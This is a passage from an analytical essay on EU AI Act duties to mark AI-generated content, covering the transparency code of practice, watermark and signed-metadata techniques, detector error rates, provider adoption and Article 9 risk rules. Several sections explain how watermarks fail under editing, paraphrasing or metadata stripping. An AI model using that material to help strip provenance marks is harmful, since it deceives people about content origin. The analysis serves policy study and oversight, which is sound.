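Point 81 of the guidelines makes a provider's resources irrelevant to technical feasibility, but point 85 allows implementation costs to count. The two points are consistent if point 85 compares the cost of a technique with its benefit rather than with the provider's budget. The Commission's wording supports this reading, because it refers to costs that are disproportionate to "marginal gains" in people's ability to recognise AI-generated content. British safety law similarly distinguishes the cost of a precaution from the employer's means.

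However, the distinction is hard to maintain for small providers. In an invented example, a detector costs €200,000 a year to run, and marking an image benefits society by one cent.

| | Large provider | Small provider |
|---|---|---|
| Images per year | 100 million | 100,000 |
| Cost per image | €0.002 | €2 |
| Benefit per image | €0.01 | €0.01 |
| Cost compared with benefit | One fifth | 200 times |

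The detector is technically feasible for both providers. But the small provider can argue, without mentioning its own finances, that the detector's cost is out of all proportion to its benefit. A provider's size may therefore still matter in the comparison of costs and benefits, even though its financial means do not count.

The Commission avoids this result by limiting the cost argument to a few narrowly defined cases. A system built into a physical product may use metadata alone if its output is mainly instructive and cannot leave the product. The Commission's example is a car's navigation system. Some business systems need no marking at all, but only if they meet three conditions:

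- the output is strictly technical, such as an engineering design;
- only a limited, predefined group of professionals within the provider's and user's organisations will see it;
- it is not meant for anyone outside, and safeguards prevent foreseeable misuse.

The Commission lists the exemption for real-time content, such as video game scenes, alongside these cases. All of them depend on what the system produces and where its output can go, so a small provider with a public image generator is not exempt, however few pictures it makes.

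Points 81 and 85 are consistent only because the Commission has given cost a smaller role than the Act's wording suggests. Article 50(2) requires providers to take implementation costs into account and does not restrict this to closed products, internal business systems or games, so a provider could reasonably ask a court to consider its costs in other cases too. The Commission's best argument is that a general exemption for small providers would defeat the purpose of the duty, because anyone who wanted unmarked pictures could use a small provider's system.

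It is also unclear how far the cost must exceed the gain. The guidelines contain nothing like HSE's disproportion factors, and they use "disproportionate" without "grossly". Their reference to marginal gains suggests that the provider should consider the extra benefit of one more technique, not the benefit of marking as a whole. A second technique that prevents very little deception could therefore be disproportionate even where the first is clearly worthwhile.

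### Two layers "so long as" one is not enough

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, turns these general terms into measures. Six independent experts led the drafting, which began in September 2025 and involved more than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments. The code uses "will" for measures that a signatory must take and "encouraged" or "may" for optional ones.

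For images, audio, video and text in a structured file such as a PDF, the code requires two layers of marking. The first is metadata recording that AI generated or altered the content. The provider signs it digitally so that software can check who signed it and whether anyone has changed it since. The second is an imperceptible watermark in the content itself, which should remain when the metadata is lost. A provider may also keep fingerprints (condensed descriptions of its outputs) or logs to check later whether its system made a given file, but these are not enough on their own.

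This requirement applies only "so long as" no single technique can, under the state of the art, provide all four qualities. In June 2026, the experts thought none could, at least for most content that people can share online. Their rule therefore depends on a finding that may become outdated, and they included a way to depart from the rule without rewriting the code.

Free-form text, such as a chatbot's reply, needs only a watermark because it cannot carry metadata. The code exempts very short text. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, said that watermarks reduce quality only in such text, and that the drafters discussed the exemption threshold with major providers before setting it at 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*).

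| Output | Marking under the code |
|---|---|
| A chatbot's reply of about 100 words | None |
| A chatbot's reply of about 500 words | Watermark |
| The same 500 words exported as a PDF | Watermark and signed metadata |
| A generated photograph | Watermark and signed metadata |
| A map on a car's closed navigation system | One layer |

The first row is difficult to reconcile with the Act. The Commission excludes single words, captions and similar short strings from the duty, but a paragraph of 100 words is ordinary text. The first sentence of Article 50(2) requires a mark on such a paragraph, with no feasibility qualifier, whereas the code requires no mark. The code's solution is practical, since software can reliably recognise a watermark only in text above a certain length. But someone who generates an essay one paragraph at a time might end up with an unmarked essay.

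Even for longer texts, a provider may restrict the detector to verified experts such as researchers, journalists and regulators, because the results may mislead ordinary users. The provider must lift this restriction when better detectors become the state of the art. Until then, members of the public may have to ask someone with access whether AI wrote an article.

### Proving that another technique is as good

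A provider may replace the two layers with other techniques, or with a single one, if it proves to the authorities that the replacement performs at least as well on all four qualities. HSE applies a similar rule to good practice. The provider should base its proof on recognised evaluation methods and benchmarks. Because these did not exist when the experts finished the code, a provider may use documented internal tests, which the authorities can review.

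This places the burden of proof on the provider that wants to do something different, but also lets the provider design the test. Outside experts may take part, but the code does not require them. An authority that wants to challenge the result can ask for the documents and access to the marking and detection tools. It must then rely on its staff's ability to judge a new watermark, since no accepted test yet exists for comparing watermarks.

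The usual two layers raise a similar difficulty, because the code sets no pass marks for them. It requires a "high level of reliability" and low error rates, and the provider must measure them on content of different lengths, sizes and subjects. The meaning of "low" makes a large difference. Suppose a detector recognises 99% of a provider's pictures and wrongly flags 1% of other pictures. A platform uses it to check a million pictures, of which 20,000 came from that provider:

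correct alarms = 99% × 20,000 = 19,800

false alarms = 1% × 980,000 = 9,800

About a third of all alarms would be false, even though the detector is right 99% of the time. This may be unacceptable for a platform that labels pictures automatically but tolerable for a journalist who investigates each alarm.

For robustness, the code lists ordinary alterations that a provider must test its marks against, including compression, screenshots, cropping, mirroring, printing and scanning, paraphrasing, and translation into another language and back. The provider must also consider deliberate attempts to remove, copy or alter the marks, but it decides which attacks are plausible. If a provider finds that 95% of its watermarks survive compression and 55% survive printing and scanning, the results are useful, but it can't tell from them whether it has complied.

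The code also reintroduces the qualifier it was meant to explain. Signatories must achieve reliability, robustness and interoperability "to the extent technically feasible", and for reliability and robustness they must also follow the state of the art. The two layers of marking are compulsory in most cases, but a signatory whose marks perform poorly can still argue that nobody could do much better. An existing coal boiler in the EU, by contrast, must meet numerical limits.

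Providers must test before they put a system on the market and regularly afterwards. They must also keep up with the state of the art, so a watermark that was adequate at launch may become inadequate. The European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, promises a review of the code at least every two years. Until a review changes the code, a provider could follow it with a watermark that no longer meets the Act's requirements.

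### Detectors that work together

The code handles interoperability in stages because only signed metadata had an established standard in June 2026. Watermarks generally need a detector made for them. Someone who doubts a picture may not know which company's system produced it, and so may have to upload it to one detector after another.

Since August 2026, signatories have had to use the established standards for metadata and publish information on how others can use their watermark detectors. By 2 February 2027, they must also introduce one or more of these solutions:

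- a common method of access that sends a query to the right detectors and lets a shared tool interpret the answers;
- a publicly readable signpost in the content, which shows which detector to use;
- a detector that several signatories share and that others can join;
- some other arrangement that achieves comparable interoperability.

The February date comes from the code. Under the Act, marking solutions for new systems already had to be interoperable in August, as far as technically feasible. The experts in effect judged that interoperable watermark detection was not yet feasible in August but could be six months later. A provider that has not signed the code cannot simply claim the same six months, though it could use the experts' judgement as evidence.

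Letting providers choose between solutions may also cause trouble. If one group adopts signposts and another adopts a common method of access, a person or platform will need a tool that handles both. The code therefore requires a shared detector to work with other detection solutions, and commits signatories to adopting common standards as these emerge. Nobody can yet know how well the different arrangements will work together.

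Signatories must generally offer detection free of charge. A provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge a reasonable fee for very large numbers of requests if its detector is expensive to run, but it may not charge authorities, researchers, journalists or civil society groups. A provider that replaces its detector must make sure the new one still recognises old marks. If a provider stops offering its detector without a replacement, for example because it closes down, it must hand the detector to the authorities.

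### Signatories and everyone else

According to Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), the Commission concluded on 8 July 2026 that the code adequately covers the legal duties, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, endorsed that assessment the next day. Signatories can therefore use the code to show that they comply with the Act. By 18 November, the European Commission (2026) had listed 103 signatories to the section on marking, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

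A provider must sign the section on marking as a whole, so it cannot accept the metadata and refuse the watermark. In return, the authorities focus on whether it has carried out the code's measures, and they may reduce a fine in light of those measures. But signing does not guarantee compliance with the law. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) warns that the code is not a safe harbour, because national authorities can still investigate what a signatory does.

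Providers that do not sign the code must show by other adequate means that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) states that not signing is not a breach of the Act. However, these providers may have to carry out a gap analysis comparing their measures with those in the code, and may receive more requests for information and for access to their systems.

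Suppose a provider has not signed and marks its pictures only with a watermark. Its gap analysis would identify the missing metadata. The provider would then have to explain why the watermark meets the four requirements by itself, or why adding metadata is infeasible or disproportionately expensive. The cost argument would be weak because metadata is cheap and its standards already exist. If the watermark is very good and anyone can detect it easily, the provider might succeed in arguing that it meets the requirements by itself.

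Under the gap analysis, it is thus up to the provider to explain itself, although Article 50(2) does not assign a burden of proof. It is uncertain whether a court would place that burden on the provider in a dispute over a fine. The Commission can tell authorities what evidence to ask for, but its guidelines cannot change who must prove a breach.

### Has the voluntary code become a minimum?

The trade associations behind the July statement objected to the draft guidelines, arguing that regulators would use the code as their benchmark, turning a voluntary instrument into a "compliance floor" for every provider. They thought authorities should measure compliance against what the Act clearly requires.

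The Commission replies that the code is voluntary and imposes nothing beyond the Act, but it also describes some of the measures as "mandatory and required for compliance with the legal obligations". A provider that refuses to sign must still take any measure the Act requires, and the code goes further than the law if it makes any other measure mandatory. The Commission can avoid both problems only by treating the measures as one sufficient way to comply. This view is supported by the code, which allows alternative techniques, and by the guidelines, which accept other adequate means.

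The associations are probably right about how authorities will use the code. An official deciding whether a watermark is good enough has little else to compare it with, and the Commission calls the code the only practical framework recognised throughout the EU. The code would then work much like a British Approved Code of Practice, except that the British codes have that effect under the 1974 act, while the EU expectation comes from non-binding guidelines.

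That argument supports making the code's status clearer, but it gives little reason to ignore the code. Words such as "robust" and "state of the art" need a benchmark. Without the code, each national authority would have to invent its own, and the standard might differ between France and Poland. If the Commission had found the code inadequate, it could have adopted common rules that bound every provider. The industry therefore had a choice between different kinds of benchmark, and the code leaves more room for alternatives than binding rules might have.

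The objection is stronger where the code's measures are hard to derive from the Act. Reasonable people can read "effective" as requiring a detector that the public can use. The word less obviously requires the detector to be free for nearly everyone, or a provider that shuts down to hand its detector to the authorities. A provider that charged every user a small fee could argue that it had met the Act's requirements, and a gap analysis would not prove it wrong.

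The final guidelines partly agree with the associations on the substance of the duty. The associations did not want AI-assisted translations and summaries to require marks automatically. The Commission exempts translations as standard editing but requires marks on summaries. The associations also wanted one marking technique to suffice for lower-risk outputs in general, arguing that several would raise costs without protecting users much more. The Commission accepts metadata alone only in narrow cases, such as the navigation system.

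The code partly accommodates the complaint that text watermarks are immature by exempting short texts and allowing providers to restrict detection. It still requires watermarks for longer texts, despite their lower reliability. This follows from the words "as far as", which require a provider to use an imperfect technique if it is the best generally available.

### Fines and the first months

National market surveillance authorities enforce the duty. The Commission's AI Office does so instead when one company provides both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, as the largest AI companies often do. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is the lower of the two.

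The two figures are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A large company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €60 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €4 million a fine of up to €120,000. Authorities must also consider the economic viability of small companies when they set a fine. A provider's limited resources can thus reduce the penalty for failing to mark content, even though they do not count when the authority decides whether marking was feasible. The code also provides for simpler compliance documents from smaller companies.

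The duty applied immediately to systems that came on the market from 2 August 2026. Providers of older systems had until 2 December under a transitional rule in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The EU adopted this amendment on 8 July and published it on 24 July, nine days before the original deadline. Nobody has to mark content generated before August.

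Four months is much shorter than the years that EU power stations had to meet new emission limits. Software is usually quicker to change than a boiler, and providers had known about the duty since the AI Act entered into force in August 2024. But the code was less than six months old at the final deadline, and the guidelines less than five, so a provider that waited to learn what "technically feasible" meant had little time to comply.

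Enforcement officially began on 2 August (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026). In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information under the Act, but according to Uuk (*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026), its questions concerned safety incidents and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor. Fines for failing to mark the output of older systems became possible only on 2 December, when the transitional period ended (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). An authority that opened a case that day would still need time to test the marks, hear from the provider and decide what had been feasible.

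## What marking can do and what companies have done

An authority that asks whether a better mark was technically feasible has to know how well existing marks work and which ones other providers already use.

### Signed metadata

When an AI system makes a picture, its software computes a hash, a short number derived from the file's contents. It then signs the hash and a statement such as "generated by model X" with a private key that only the provider holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the statement and recompute the hash to see whether the picture has changed. Many providers follow C2PA, a standard from an industry coalition that includes Adobe, Microsoft and Google.

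Such a signature is practically impossible to forge if the provider keeps its key safe, and signing does not alter the picture. However, Fritz (2026) warns in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content*, a study for the European Commission, that a signature proves who made a statement but not that it is true. C2PA metadata is also often larger than 10 kilobytes and sometimes larger than the picture itself, and many hosting services delete large blocks of metadata to save space.

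OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) adds that resizing a picture or converting it to another format can destroy the metadata, as a screenshot does. A picture without a signature may therefore come from a camera, from a generator that does not sign its output, or from one that does. This is why OpenAI's checking tool gives no verdict when it finds no mark.

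### Watermarks in pictures, video and sound

Some software adds a watermark to the finished picture. According to *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey of the field, this leaves the mark vulnerable to geometric changes.

Other methods work while the model generates the picture. A diffusion model starts with random noise and gradually turns it into an image. The provider can hide a pattern in that noise, and the detector later estimates the noise from the picture and looks for the pattern. Developers can also train one neural network to hide a signal and another to find it. They simulate compression and cropping during training to make the signal resistant to both.

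Watermarking every frame of a video is slow, because a clip contains thousands of them. VideoSeal, an open-source system, computes a watermark only for some frames and copies it to the frames between them. Fritz reports that its watermark survives compression and geometric changes better than image watermarks adapted for video, but that extreme warping still weakens it. Developers have tested most video watermarks only on short clips and designed most of them to protect copyright. OpenAI warns on its help page that its audio detector may miss the watermark in a short or compressed clip.

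There is no accepted test, so one developer may try light compression and another heavy cropping, and their detection rates are not comparable. Fritz recommends measuring detection again after each of several standard changes, such as compression at two fixed quality levels and a crop that keeps the central 80% of the image. When he finished his manuscript in October 2025, Google had published too little about its watermark, SynthID, for him to assess it. OpenAI has since adopted SynthID for its images and audio.

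A determined person can still remove a watermark. Fritz expects a continuing arms race and finds it hard to imagine a completely robust method. Software can also look for traces of AI in unmarked content, but its accuracy drops when a new generator leaves different traces. In June 2026, Bontcheva and colleagues did not consider this kind of detection mature enough to meet the Act's requirements.

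### Why text loses its mark

A language model writes one token at a time, usually choosing from several plausible candidates. In one common kind of watermark, the software uses a secret key to pick a favoured half of the candidates at each step, and slightly raises their chance of being chosen. Readers notice nothing, but a detector with the key can count the favoured tokens. They should make up about 50% of the tokens in ordinary text and a larger share in marked text.

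Suppose that the watermark raises the share to 61%. In 200 tokens of unmarked text, the detector will find about 100 favoured tokens, with a standard deviation of:

√(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7

If the detector flags every passage with 117 or more favoured tokens, it will wrongly flag about 1% of unmarked passages. Marked passages average 122 favoured tokens, but about a fifth of them fall below 117 by chance, and the detector misses those.

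In many schemes, replacing one token also disturbs the count for the next few, because the preceding tokens determine which candidates the key favours. If each choice depends on the two tokens before it and someone replaces a quarter of all tokens, only 0.75³, or 42%, of the positions still carry the signal. The table shows roughly how often the detector in this example would then recognise marked text.

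| Length of text | Unedited | A quarter of tokens replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 79% | 15% |
| 1,000 tokens | Almost 100% | 74% |

The numbers in this example are chosen to resemble those for OpenAI's text watermark, which may work differently. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that the detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages when set to flag 1% of unmarked text by mistake, and 17% after someone changes a quarter of the words.

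If a teacher checks 1,000 such passages, 100 of them written by ChatGPT, this editing cuts the number of ChatGPT passages flagged from about 80 to 17. About 9 of the other passages are still wrongly flagged.

Longer texts make a watermark easier to detect, but not if the model has no choice of words. A request for the exact wording of a law has only one correct answer, so a watermark cannot favour one token over another without introducing a mistake.

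Robustness also conflicts with protection against forgery. Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, another study for the Commission, explains that if a mark survives substantial editing, someone can change what the text says and leave the mark in place. If a chatbot wrote that a medicine is safe for children and a forger inserted the word "not", the detector would still attribute the passage to the chatbot's provider. A digital signature would expose the change, but Puccetti found that combining a watermark with signed metadata did not fully solve the problem, because a forger can delete the signature before editing the text.

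These findings support some claims of infeasibility better than others. A provider can credibly say that no available text watermark is both robust and hard to forge. It would have more trouble arguing that watermarking costs too much or spoils its product, because Puccetti found that watermarking took little computing compared with generating the text and did not significantly reduce its quality. No provider can achieve interoperability alone, but Puccetti thinks providers could do so by agreeing on a shared system for checking text. A firm that calls interoperability infeasible may therefore only mean that its competitors have not agreed to such a system.

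### How many providers mark their output

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, examined 50 widely used image generators before the legal duty applied. They made at least two images with each system, one from the neutral prompt "A PhD student" and one from a request for a deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then inspected the metadata, ran the available detectors and read each provider's documentation.

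The researchers found machine-readable marking in 19 systems, or 38%. Five of these marked only some of their images, so 14 appeared to mark consistently. Twelve systems used metadata, which users can easily remove, and eight used an invisible watermark. The true number of systems with marking may be somewhat higher, because the researchers would have missed a watermark that had no public detector and wasn't mentioned in the documentation.

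Whether a system marked its images depended heavily on who had built the model. Eight of the ten companies that ran their own model in their own product marked their images, but only 11 of the other 40 systems did. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs supply an open-source watermark with some of their models, yet the researchers could not find it in many of the apps built on them. Marking was feasible for these apps because the tool was free and available, but it had been switched off or left out somewhere between the model and the finished app.

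Large companies may also have a commercial reason to mark their models' output. Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that models can get worse when developers train them on AI-generated content, so a company that collects training data from the web benefits from recognising its own output. A small app developer that rents a model doesn't have this reason, and its customers may prefer pictures that nobody can identify as artificial.

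Some providers have also been slow to offer detectors. In 2026, Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reported on 243 tests of providers' detectors. Seven providers appeared to have no dedicated public detector, although the law now required one. Only one of the others had a detector that recognised every image from its own generator. Because one company managed this, the others' failures to recognise their own unedited output are hard to blame on the limits of the technology.

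Even a signed and watermarked picture can reach viewers with no indication of its origin, because social media platforms decide whether to keep the metadata and show a label. Fritz found that many platforms remove metadata to save space or protect privacy. The EU's code of practice encourages, but does not require, signatories that run platforms to preserve it. Garina (2026) notes in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that the Commission's draft guidelines generally did not treat platforms that only host content as deployers, so the AI Act's duty to label deepfakes falls on others. The EU's Digital Services Act places separate duties on the largest platforms.

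### What the companies had pledged

Companies had promised to mark AI-generated content before any law required it. In July 2023, seven of them, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments at the White House to develop robust mechanisms, such as provenance or watermarking systems, for audio and visual content from their public systems. But the commitment covered only systems "introduced after the watermarking system is developed" and set no deadline, so a company that never finished its watermark would not have to mark anything.

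In February 2024, twenty companies signed an accord at the Munich Security Conference against deceptive AI content in that year's elections. They promised to work toward attaching machine-readable information to realistic audio, video and images, "as appropriate". It would be almost impossible to prove that a company had broken this promise, because the company could say that it was still working toward marking or that a mark wasn't appropriate.

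The companies nevertheless delivered part of what they had pledged. OpenAI began adding signed metadata to its images in 2024, and the 2025 audit found marks in images from ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Bing. The pledges may not have been the reason, because Midjourney had signed neither pledge and also added metadata.

The more robust measures took longer. OpenAI added a watermark to its images in May 2026, almost three years after the White House pledge, and to its audio in July 2026. The companies had also promised in 2023 to develop tools for checking whether content came from their systems. OpenAI tested an image classifier with researchers in 2024 but first offered the public a preview of its checking tool in May 2026, less than three months before the EU's duty was due to apply.

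Neither pledge covered text.

### The watermark that OpenAI kept back

In August 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had a highly accurate watermark for ChatGPT's text but had not released it. According to The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught*, the watermark and its detector had been ready for about a year, and the company was divided over whether to use them. Some users had said they would use ChatGPT less if it marked its text. OpenAI publicly gave other reasons for not releasing the watermark, including that it could stigmatize people who rely on AI to write in a foreign language.

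If the watermark was ready in the summer of 2023, OpenAI had it at about the time it made its White House commitment. Withholding it broke no promise, because the commitment did not cover text. But outsiders could not know the watermark existed until someone told a newspaper. In the ratchet effect, companies hold back because they fear a stricter legal minimum. OpenAI reportedly feared losing customers instead, but a regulator would have been just as poorly informed.

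OpenAI changed course when the law required it, announcing a watermark for text in the EU on 5 October 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* described text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations". *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reported that the system is called textGrain. It applies to eligible output from ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in the EU, and developers anywhere can switch it on when they use OpenAI's models in their own products.

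Researchers get access to the detector first, which the code of practice permits for text. Scott Aaronson, who had worked on text watermarking at OpenAI, said he was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public still had no effective detection tools (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*).

The fear of annoying users had some basis. Anthropic had explained its text watermark in August, and Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) reported that many people were upset about it, although Google already seemed to be doing something similar with Gemini. Even users with nothing to hide had reason to object. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, pointed out that the watermark also marks text that Anthropic's model, Claude, has only proofread, even though the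 Act exempts such text. Someone who writes a letter and asks Claude to correct the spelling may find that a detector attributes the letter to AI.

A legal duty reduces this commercial problem. In 2024, a student who disliked OpenAI's watermark could have switched to a competitor without one. Now that the largest providers must all mark text in the EU, a provider that complies loses fewer customers to the others. People can still use a small service that ignores the law or run an open model themselves.

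The unreleased watermark is good evidence that some form of text marking was technically feasible in 2023, but weaker evidence that robust marking was. If textGrain, released three years later, misses 83% of passages after moderate editing, OpenAI could reasonably have doubted that its earlier system would work well in practice. If Article 50(2) had applied at the time, it would still have required OpenAI to use an imperfect mark.

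OpenAI marks text by default only in the EU, but developers can choose marking worldwide, which confirms that the technology works equally well elsewhere. OpenAI may sincerely doubt that text watermarks do more good than harm, and it is free to act on that doubt where no law requires them. But that doubt is about whether marking is desirable, so it would not support a claim that marking is technically infeasible.

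## Legal safety duties for high-risk and frontier AI

The AI Act imposes stricter duties on "high-risk" systems, which can harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Examples include software that sifts job applications, scores borrowers or controls part of a medical device. Article 9 requires providers to manage the risks of such a system throughout its life. The qualifier that limits this duty changed during the negotiations.

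### From "as far as possible" to "technically feasible"

The Commission's April 2021 proposal required providers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development. The phrase came from medical device law, but the proposal left out the definition that lets a device maker stop adding safeguards when another would do more harm than good. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) compared this draft with the amendments. The member states in the Council wanted to limit Article 9 to the most likely risks and to those a provider could "reasonably" mitigate. In June 2023 the European Parliament replaced "as far as possible" with "as far as technically feasible" and added several references to reasonableness.

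The adopted version, which appears on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, takes something from each draft.

| | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing risk by design | "as far as possible" | "as far as technically feasible" | "in as far as technically feasible" |
| Remaining risk | "judged acceptable" | "reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "judged to be acceptable" |
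| Weighing measures against the system's benefits | Not mentioned | Required | Not mentioned |

A provider therefore has to pass two tests. Suppose, with invented figures, that a recruitment tool wrongly rejects 7% of qualified applicants over 50, and that better training data would cut this to 5%. The provider must use the better data even if it considers 7% acceptable, because the improvement is feasible. If nobody can get below 5%, the provider must still decide whether 5% is acceptable. If it is not, the provider may not put the tool on the market, even though it has done everything feasible to reduce the risk.

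Article 9(3) weakens this scheme. It keeps the Council's idea of limiting the article to risks that the provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design or technical information. Read literally, this excludes the risks that are hardest to reduce from the whole article, including its test of acceptability. A court could avoid that result by pointing out that the provider must also judge the system's "overall residual risk", but the wording still lets providers argue for the literal reading.

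### Whether cost counts under Article 9

The word "reasonably" in Article 9(3) may also allow arguments about cost. Teichmann goes further in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* and reads the adopted article as a version of ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), including its gross disproportion test.

The rule would be workable, but it is hard to find in the text. Article 9 does not mention gross disproportion, nor does it mention costs, as Article 50(2) does. Teichmann's position has better support in proportionality, a general principle of EU law, and in the requirement that measures be "appropriate and targeted".

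People applying the article may unknowingly add cost to its feasibility test. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the Act into a checklist for hiring software. For each remaining risk, the checklist has the provider explain why elimination is "not reasonably feasible", whereas the Act uses the word "technically". A provider that rejects a €2 million fix for a small hiring tool could easily argue that the fix is not reasonably feasible, but would have more trouble arguing that it is not technically feasible.

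### The case for ALARP

Fraser and Bello y Villarino wrote before the final negotiations and hoped to influence them. They mainly supported Parliament's references to reasonableness, and suggested ALARP as a possible "third way" between the Commission's wording and Parliament's. Their argument has five steps:

1. "As far as possible" excludes cost. The Commission had insisted on that reading for medical devices.
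2. Without cost, the duty has no clear end, because an engineer can always add one more safeguard. The bodies that certify medical devices complained that they no longer knew where to stop.
3. Firms will stop somewhere anyway and conceal the reason. One trade article advised device makers to keep their economic analysis in a separate document.
4. The "state of the art" does not supply a principled stopping point, because it may mean only what large companies currently do. In early 2023 Google said that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepted, in order to compete with OpenAI.
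5. It is therefore better to let firms weigh costs openly, with a margin in favour of safety. ALARP provides that margin, and widens it as the risk grows.

The second step is convincing, and it applies to "technically feasible" almost as well as to "as far as possible". The third rests on a few comments from the device trade but is plausible. The fourth is also a problem for ALARP, because British inspectors usually start with good practice rather than a calculation. An ALARP duty for AI would therefore also depend on what large companies do until a regulator had evaluated their methods.

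Fraser and Bello y Villarino raise two objections to their own position. A company that weighs costs will tend to resolve doubts in its own favour, and engineers have no special authority to decide how much discrimination society should tolerate. They reply that strict wording only passes these judgements to standards committees, which consist largely of industry insiders and have little experience of human rights. They propose that regulators issue guidance and that the people affected have a say.

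ALARP also has supports in British law that Article 9 lacks. A prosecuted employer must prove that it could not reasonably have done more, and HSE inspectors can challenge the employer's figures, whereas most providers of high-risk AI certify their own systems. HSE also publishes a monetary value for preventing a death, but there is no agreed value for preventing software from rejecting a qualified applicant because of her age. EU law does not generally accept cost alone as a justification for discrimination, so applying a disproportion test to that risk could conflict with other legislation.

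### A standard without a pass mark

Providers will probably look for practical answers in prEN 18228, a technical standard on risk management that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing at the Commission's request. If the Commission cites the final version in the Official Journal, authorities will presume that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers.

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (May 2026 draft) requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Operators of coal boilers can look up an emission range, whereas providers of hiring software are given only a procedure for choosing a limit. Two recruitment companies could therefore set their limits for wrongful rejections at 6% and 3%, and both could follow the standard if they had evidence for their choices.

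The draft defines "state of the art" as accepted good practice, much as the Commission does for Article 50(2). Under this definition, a provider would not have to adopt a promising new method of reducing bias until the field had accepted it.

The text may still change. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (ETUC, 2026) reports that the committee finished a draft in December and sent it to the Commission before the public enquiry. The Serbian standards institute's project page, *naSRPS EN 18228:2026* (ISS, 2026), says a twelve-week ballot opened on 7 May. The German enquiry, announced in DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), did not close until 11 November.

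### Later dates, and an early ban

The lack of standards is one reason Article 9 does not yet apply. In the Digital Omnibus of July 2026, the European Union postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the duties apply from 2 August 2028.

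For a system put on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only if the provider later changes its design significantly. Until then, the provider may keep selling new copies of the same type and model. Only systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030. A company that finds a safer design in 2029 may hesitate to adopt it, because the change could bring the whole system under the Act.

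The same regulation introduced a ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026, on providers supplying systems intended to generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images of real people. The ban also covers systems that could foreseeably and reproducibly generate such material, unless they have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. According to the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match state-of-the-art measures and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The usual filters are therefore not enough if users easily get round them. "Sufficiently" is vague, but the authority can test whether the safeguards work as well as compare them with those of competitors.

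### "Acceptable" risk from frontier models

Article 9 covers systems with a particular high-risk use. Separate rules cover the most capable general-purpose models, often called frontier models. If a developer uses more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train a model, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and the developer must assess and mitigate that risk. The Safety and Security chapter of a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to do this.

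The main qualifiers in that chapter are "state of the art", "appropriate" and "acceptable". "State of the art" means the forefront of research and technology, beyond best practice, so it is a much stricter term here than in the draft standard for high-risk systems. An "appropriate" measure is one that is suitable and necessary for its purpose, whether it comes from best practice, the state of the art or something newer. A developer may go ahead only if the risk is "acceptable" under criteria that it writes itself and must justify.

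The code limits this freedom by requiring a safety margin. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the margin must allow for later improvements in the model, tests that fail to draw out everything it can do, and safeguards that users might bypass. Suppose a developer decides that a model is too dangerous if it can guide a beginner through six of the ten steps needed to make a weapon, and tests show that the model manages five. If the tests could easily have missed a step, the developer should add safeguards now. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies' own frameworks often leave out such margins.

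The criteria can also lack substance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 4% on how well it defined the level of risk it would tolerate, partly because its references to "appropriate" and "acceptable" levels were "vague and discretionary". The code lets the AI Office, which supervises these developers, demand better reasons, but it sets no number to compare them with.

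The Act requires measures for these models to be proportionate to the risks and to reflect their severity and probability, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) note in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. A developer can therefore object to an expensive measure against a trivial risk, but the requirement doesn't specify how disproportionate the cost must be.

### Reasonable care or a published plan

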